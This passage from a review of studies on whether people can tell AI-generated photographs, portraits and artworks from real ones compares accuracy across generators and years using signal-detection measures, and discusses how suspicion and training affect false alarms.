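People who recognise an AI style can also mistake real photographs that resemble it for generated ones, which may be why HPBench participants so often mistrusted real landscapes. Professional landscape photographs often have dramatic light and strong colours, which many people now associate with AI generators. Tests that use such photographs may therefore make landscapes seem harder to judge than tests that use ordinary snapshots. Something similar may happen with video. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) tested 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips and found that people often mistook natural scenes for AI.

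The choice of generator has the largest measured effect. In Högemann and colleagues' study, which used only pictures without people, the gap between the best and worst generators was 58 points. Comparisons between kinds of picture are therefore hard to interpret when the kinds came from different generators. In the Toruń study, for example, the AI-generated faces came from ThisPersonDoesNotExist, a website that shows GAN faces, while GPT-4o made the AI-generated pictures for the other categories. The GAN faces in Microsoft's quiz raise the same problem.

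HPBench and Lee and colleagues' experiment are more informative here, because each team produced its AI-generated images in the same way for every subject. In both, people did better than average on images of humans. They did worse than average on landscapes in HPBench and on indoor scenes in Lee and colleagues' experiment. These results are modest evidence that pictures of people are somewhat easier to judge than many scenes without people. But Lee and colleagues' participants did best on food, so the results don't show that faces are easier than everything else.

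### Art

With art, people have to judge whether a person or an AI system made the picture. Odd lighting or anatomy is weaker evidence of AI in a painting than in a photograph, because painters often depart from reality on purpose.

Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with images in similar styles from DALL·E 2, an older diffusion model. They asked 137 people which picture in each pair came from a computer. The participants did slightly better than chance. The text doesn't give their average score, only that it was 0.31 standard deviations above 50%, which on a test of 50 pairs probably means between 52% and 55%.

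The test was harder because the pictures were only 200 pixels wide, which hides brushwork, and because the team had removed AI-generated images that did not fit the painter's style. The works were also obscure, so few participants would have recognised them.

A separate group of 127 people, who did not know that any of the works were AI-generated, chose the work they liked better. They preferred the AI-generated works, and tended to like most the ones that the first group found easiest to detect (correlation 0.42). Some visible quality apparently made these pictures both attractive and recognisable as AI-generated, but differences in brightness, contrast and visual complexity did not account for it.

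In *Distinguishing Human from Machine*, Razak (2026) showed 12 works, half of them AI-generated, to 33 high-school students taking art courses. They were right 59.8% of the time overall and exactly 50% of the time on AI-generated works. These figures imply that students called only about 30% of the human-made works AI-generated, so they had some ability to tell the two kinds apart (d′ of about 0.51) and leaned towards answering "human", although Razak equates the 50% with random guessing. The test used very few works, and if they varied in difficulty as much as Högemann and colleagues' images did, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

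Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, used a much larger collection. They obtained 280 works in seven styles, including anime, watercolour and photography, directly from 53 artists. They then used software to write captions for some of these works and gave the captions to five generators, which produced 350 comparable images. They also cropped out signatures, which would have shown which works were human-made.

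Three groups judged the pictures: 177 crowd workers, 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media, and 13 artists experienced in identifying AI-generated images. Participants could answer "unsure", and the team discarded answers about any picture the participant had seen before. The crowd workers generally could not tell human art from AI-generated images. The professional artists did much better, and the 13 experts did better still. The experts sometimes mistook human work for AI because they read an artist's mistakes or weaker technique as signs of AI generation.

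Van Hees and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between art experience and detection. Their participants, mostly young people recruited through a university, rated their own interest and knowledge on a sliding scale. These ratings may be a poor measure of working artists' practical skill. However, the artists in Ha and colleagues' study were volunteers, and those who felt confident of spotting AI may have been more likely to take part.

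The best automatic detector in the study, a commercial system called Hive, outperformed all three groups. It classified 98% of the pictures correctly and never labelled a human work as AI-generated. It was less reliable after the team altered the AI-generated images with Glaze, a tool that subtly changes a picture to protect artists' styles from imitation. At Glaze's high setting, Hive detected only 68% of the altered images.

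## Whether accuracy fell as image generators improved, 2022 to 2026

Image generators have clearly improved since 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows pictures that four leading generators made from the same prompt, for a person presenting a diagram of cell division in a university meeting room. The pictures range from DALL-E 2's in March 2022 to Google's Nano Banana Pro's in November 2025, and the later ones are much more realistic. But a few samples can't show how often people mistake such images for photographs.

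Accuracy was 61% in HPBench in 2023 and 62% in Microsoft's quiz in 2024, but the two differed in their images, participants and curation, so the similar scores do not show that accuracy held steady. In the Northwestern experiment, also in 2024, accuracy was about 75%. Differences in method can therefore hide the effect of better generators or be mistaken for it.

Researchers can isolate the effect of better generators by showing the same people images from old and new generators, mixed with the same real photographs. They can instead repeat a survey every year or so with the latest generator, but the results will also reflect changes in the viewers, who may have learned to recognise AI styles.

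### Epoch AI's comparison of older and newer generators

*People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares results for several generations of model. US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only about 54% of the time.

Das describes 54% as close to chance. That is correct if 54% is accuracy on an even mix of real and AI-generated images. However, Das's summary refers to how often people identify AI-generated images, which suggests a hit rate. A hit rate has no fixed chance level, because people who guess will call real and AI-generated images "AI" equally often. If the adults also called 54% of real photographs AI-generated, they could not tell the two apart. If they called only 36% of them AI-generated, they had some ability:

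54% as accuracy, with no bias: d′ = 2 × z(0.54) ≈ 0.20

54% as hit rate, with a false alarm rate of 36%: d′ = z(0.54) − z(0.36) ≈ 0.46

Both readings imply that d′ fell substantially. If the figures are accuracy, it fell from about 1.11 to 0.20. If they are hit rates and people judged the same real photographs throughout, the false alarm rate cancels out and d′ fell by z(0.71) − z(0.54), or about 0.45.

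The recent group may include models from companies other than Midjourney, so differences between companies' models could explain part of the fall. The summary also doesn't give the sample size, describe the images or explain how Das chose them, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

### A survey repeated in 2023, 2024 and 2025

The survey software company Conjointly asked US adults to tell real images from AI-generated ones in June 2023, October 2024 and September 2025. In the second survey, reported in *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, 310 people correctly identified 51% of the real images and 48% of the AI-generated ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. Both percentages were lower than in 2023, but the share of people who felt confident or extremely confident of telling the images apart had risen from 31% to 42%.

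In the third survey, described in Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, 301 people judged six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Davenport (2025), the company's marketing manager, announced that accuracy had declined to chance levels. But accuracy was already at chance in October 2024, so the decline must have happened before then. The third survey therefore adds little evidence of a trend. It also used only twelve images. If they varied in difficulty as much as those Högemann and colleagues used, the survey's margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

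### Photographs of damaged goods and other legal evidence

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested images like those people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs in ten categories, choosing ones with ordinary faults such as motion blur or poor framing over studio-quality pictures. GPT-4o then described each photograph, including its imperfections, and six generators each made one image from the description. The team did not select the most convincing results.

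The 136 participants each judged ten real and ten AI-generated images. They answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time, and the accuracy figures exclude those answers. Participants were right 64.8% of the time, with a hit rate of 65.4% and a false alarm rate of 35.8%. The resulting d′ of 0.76 is higher than the 0.58 in HPBench, even though the generators were much newer. This may be because the images were not curated, whereas the HPBench team had discarded images with obvious flaws.

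The average also hides very large differences between generators. The hit rates in the table below come from Tan and colleagues. The other two columns are calculated from each hit rate and the overall false alarm rate.

| Generator | Hit rate | Accuracy on an even mix | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 56% | 0.33 |
| Flux 2 Max | 51.0% | 58% | 0.39 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 52.5% | 58% | 0.43 |
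| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 63% | 0.68 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 83.1% | 74% | 1.32 |
| Qwen Image Plus | 93.0% | 79% | 1.84 |

Participants in Tan and colleagues' study still had a weak ability to tell images made by Gemini 3 Pro Image and Flux 2 Max from real photographs. They called close to 50% of each generator's images AI-generated, but only 35.8% of the real photographs. Tan and colleagues nevertheless call the results for both generators indistinguishable from chance, because the hit rates are close to 50%.

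The ranking of generators is more reliable here than in most of the earlier tests. Each generator produced 200 images, which received about 218 answers in total, so most answers were about different images and a few unusual ones could not decide the result. Four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged the same images and did worst on almost the same generators as people did. On average, the models detected 98% of the Qwen images but only 6% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image.

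The hit rate was 14 points lower for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image than for its older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The gap may not be due to progress alone, because the older model was built for speed and the newer one is a flagship. Recent generators are also not always convincing, as the results for Hunyuan and Qwen show. The choice of generator mattered just as much in Högemann and colleagues' study, where people recognised only 29% of the FLUX.1-dev images.

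### Why portraits produced scores of both 54% and 85%

Pavão found 54% accuracy with images from Midjourney V7, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's analysis, but deliberately made the test difficult. The real pictures came from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images, and had captions beginning with "a man" or "a woman". Pavão used these captions as prompts, ran each several times and kept the most realistic results. Participants correctly identified 51.8% of the AI-generated images and 55.8% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.19. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%.

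HPBench also used curated Midjourney images, and its participants were about 65% accurate on pictures of a man or a woman. Comparison with Pavão's result suggests that accuracy fell by 11 points between V5 and V7. However, HPBench participants worked under supervision and took about 18 seconds per image, while Pavão's took about seven. The unsupervised crowd workers in HPBench's second round scored 49.9% across all subjects, slightly lower than Pavão's participants scored with the newer generator.

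*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports much higher accuracy, averaging 85.2%. From August 2025 to January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged ten real portraits and ten AI-generated ones, five from ChatGPT-4o and five from Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reuses these data, so its figure of about 85% does not independently confirm the result. This second paper reports 85.7% accuracy on real portraits and 84.7% on AI-generated ones, which implies a d′ of about 2.1.

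Several features of the test probably made it easier than Pavão's:

- **How the team made the images.** Each generator looked at a real portrait, wrote a prompt to recreate it and then produced the picture. Kim and Kim describe no step in which they picked the most convincing results.
- **A recognisable style.** About 69% of participants said they had relied on a painting-like or artificial look, and 65% on skin or fabric texture. Among people using phones, those who named texture scored about 4 points higher than others of the same age and sex who otherwise named the same cues.
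- **Practice.** Participants began with four practice images and learned whether each answer was right. Two were real and the others came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, so people saw an example from every source in the main test. All the real portraits came from one collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ, which may have made them easier to recognise as a group.
- **Who took part.** The participants were volunteers who found the test through online communities and social media. Accuracy among phone users fell by about 0.6 points per year of age, so a sample with more older people would probably have scored lower.

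Kim and Kim did not measure how much each feature contributed. They warn that the result does not show people have become better at detecting AI-generated images, although they think growing familiarity with such images may have helped.

Participants in Pavão's study and in Kim and Kim's judged pictures of people made by generators available by mid-2025, yet the two groups' accuracy differed by 31 points, much more than the 17-point fall in Epoch AI's figures. A researcher comparing a 2023 test with a 2026 test could therefore find a large fall or a large rise, depending on the tests chosen.

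### Real photographs mistaken for AI-generated images

Accuracy can also fall because people become more suspicious of real photographs. People who answer "AI" more readily catch more AI-generated images but also label more real ones as AI, even if the images have not changed.

The table below shows what would happen if HPBench participants kept their d′ of 0.58 but became more suspicious. The first row uses their actual results and the others are calculated.

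| Bias | Accuracy on AI-generated images | Accuracy on real images | Overall, half AI-generated | Overall, one in ten AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly towards "real" (c = 0.15) | 56% | 67% | 61% | 66% |
| Slightly towards "AI" (c = −0.15) | 67% | 56% | 61% | 57% |
| Strongly towards "AI" (c = −0.50) | 79% | 42% | 60% | 45% |

If viewers grew more suspicious, their overall accuracy would barely change in a test with equal numbers of real and AI-generated pictures. It would fall much more where most pictures are real, and strongly suspicious viewers would be wrong more often than right.

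Existing tests do not show whether suspicion has grown. The false alarm rate was 33% in HPBench in 2023. In 2024 it was 26% in the Northwestern experiment and 41% in Microsoft's quiz, and in 2025 it was 44% in Pavão's test. In later tests it was 36% for the legal evidence and 14% for Kim and Kim's portraits. The rate does not rise steadily, and each test used different real photographs, including the misleading military pictures in Microsoft's quiz.

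Suspicion also depends on what a picture shows. Tan and colleagues' participants called 51% of real receipts AI-generated, compared with 31% of real photographs of damaged electronics. They caught 71% of the AI-generated receipts but only 57% of the AI-generated electronics. They were nevertheless worse at telling real from fake for receipts (d′ = 0.52) than for electronics (d′ = 0.66), because much of their success with fake receipts came from distrusting receipts in general. They may have distrusted receipts because they knew that image generators often garbled text.

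In a study published in August 2026, the user-experience research company Nielsen Norman Group compared AI-generated images with stock photographs on company web pages. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an account written by AI, people trusted the pages equally unless they suspected that an image was AI-generated. Suspicion reduced trust even when the photograph was real. One participant dismissed a picture of real people as fake, although the researchers had asked only about trust in the company. The study was about trust rather than accuracy, so it does not show how often people mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones.

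Training can reduce false alarms, as it did for the intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues tested. According to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way*, the lesson covered patterns in both real and AI-generated images. This may be why the analysts became better at recognising real photographs instead of just becoming more suspicious.
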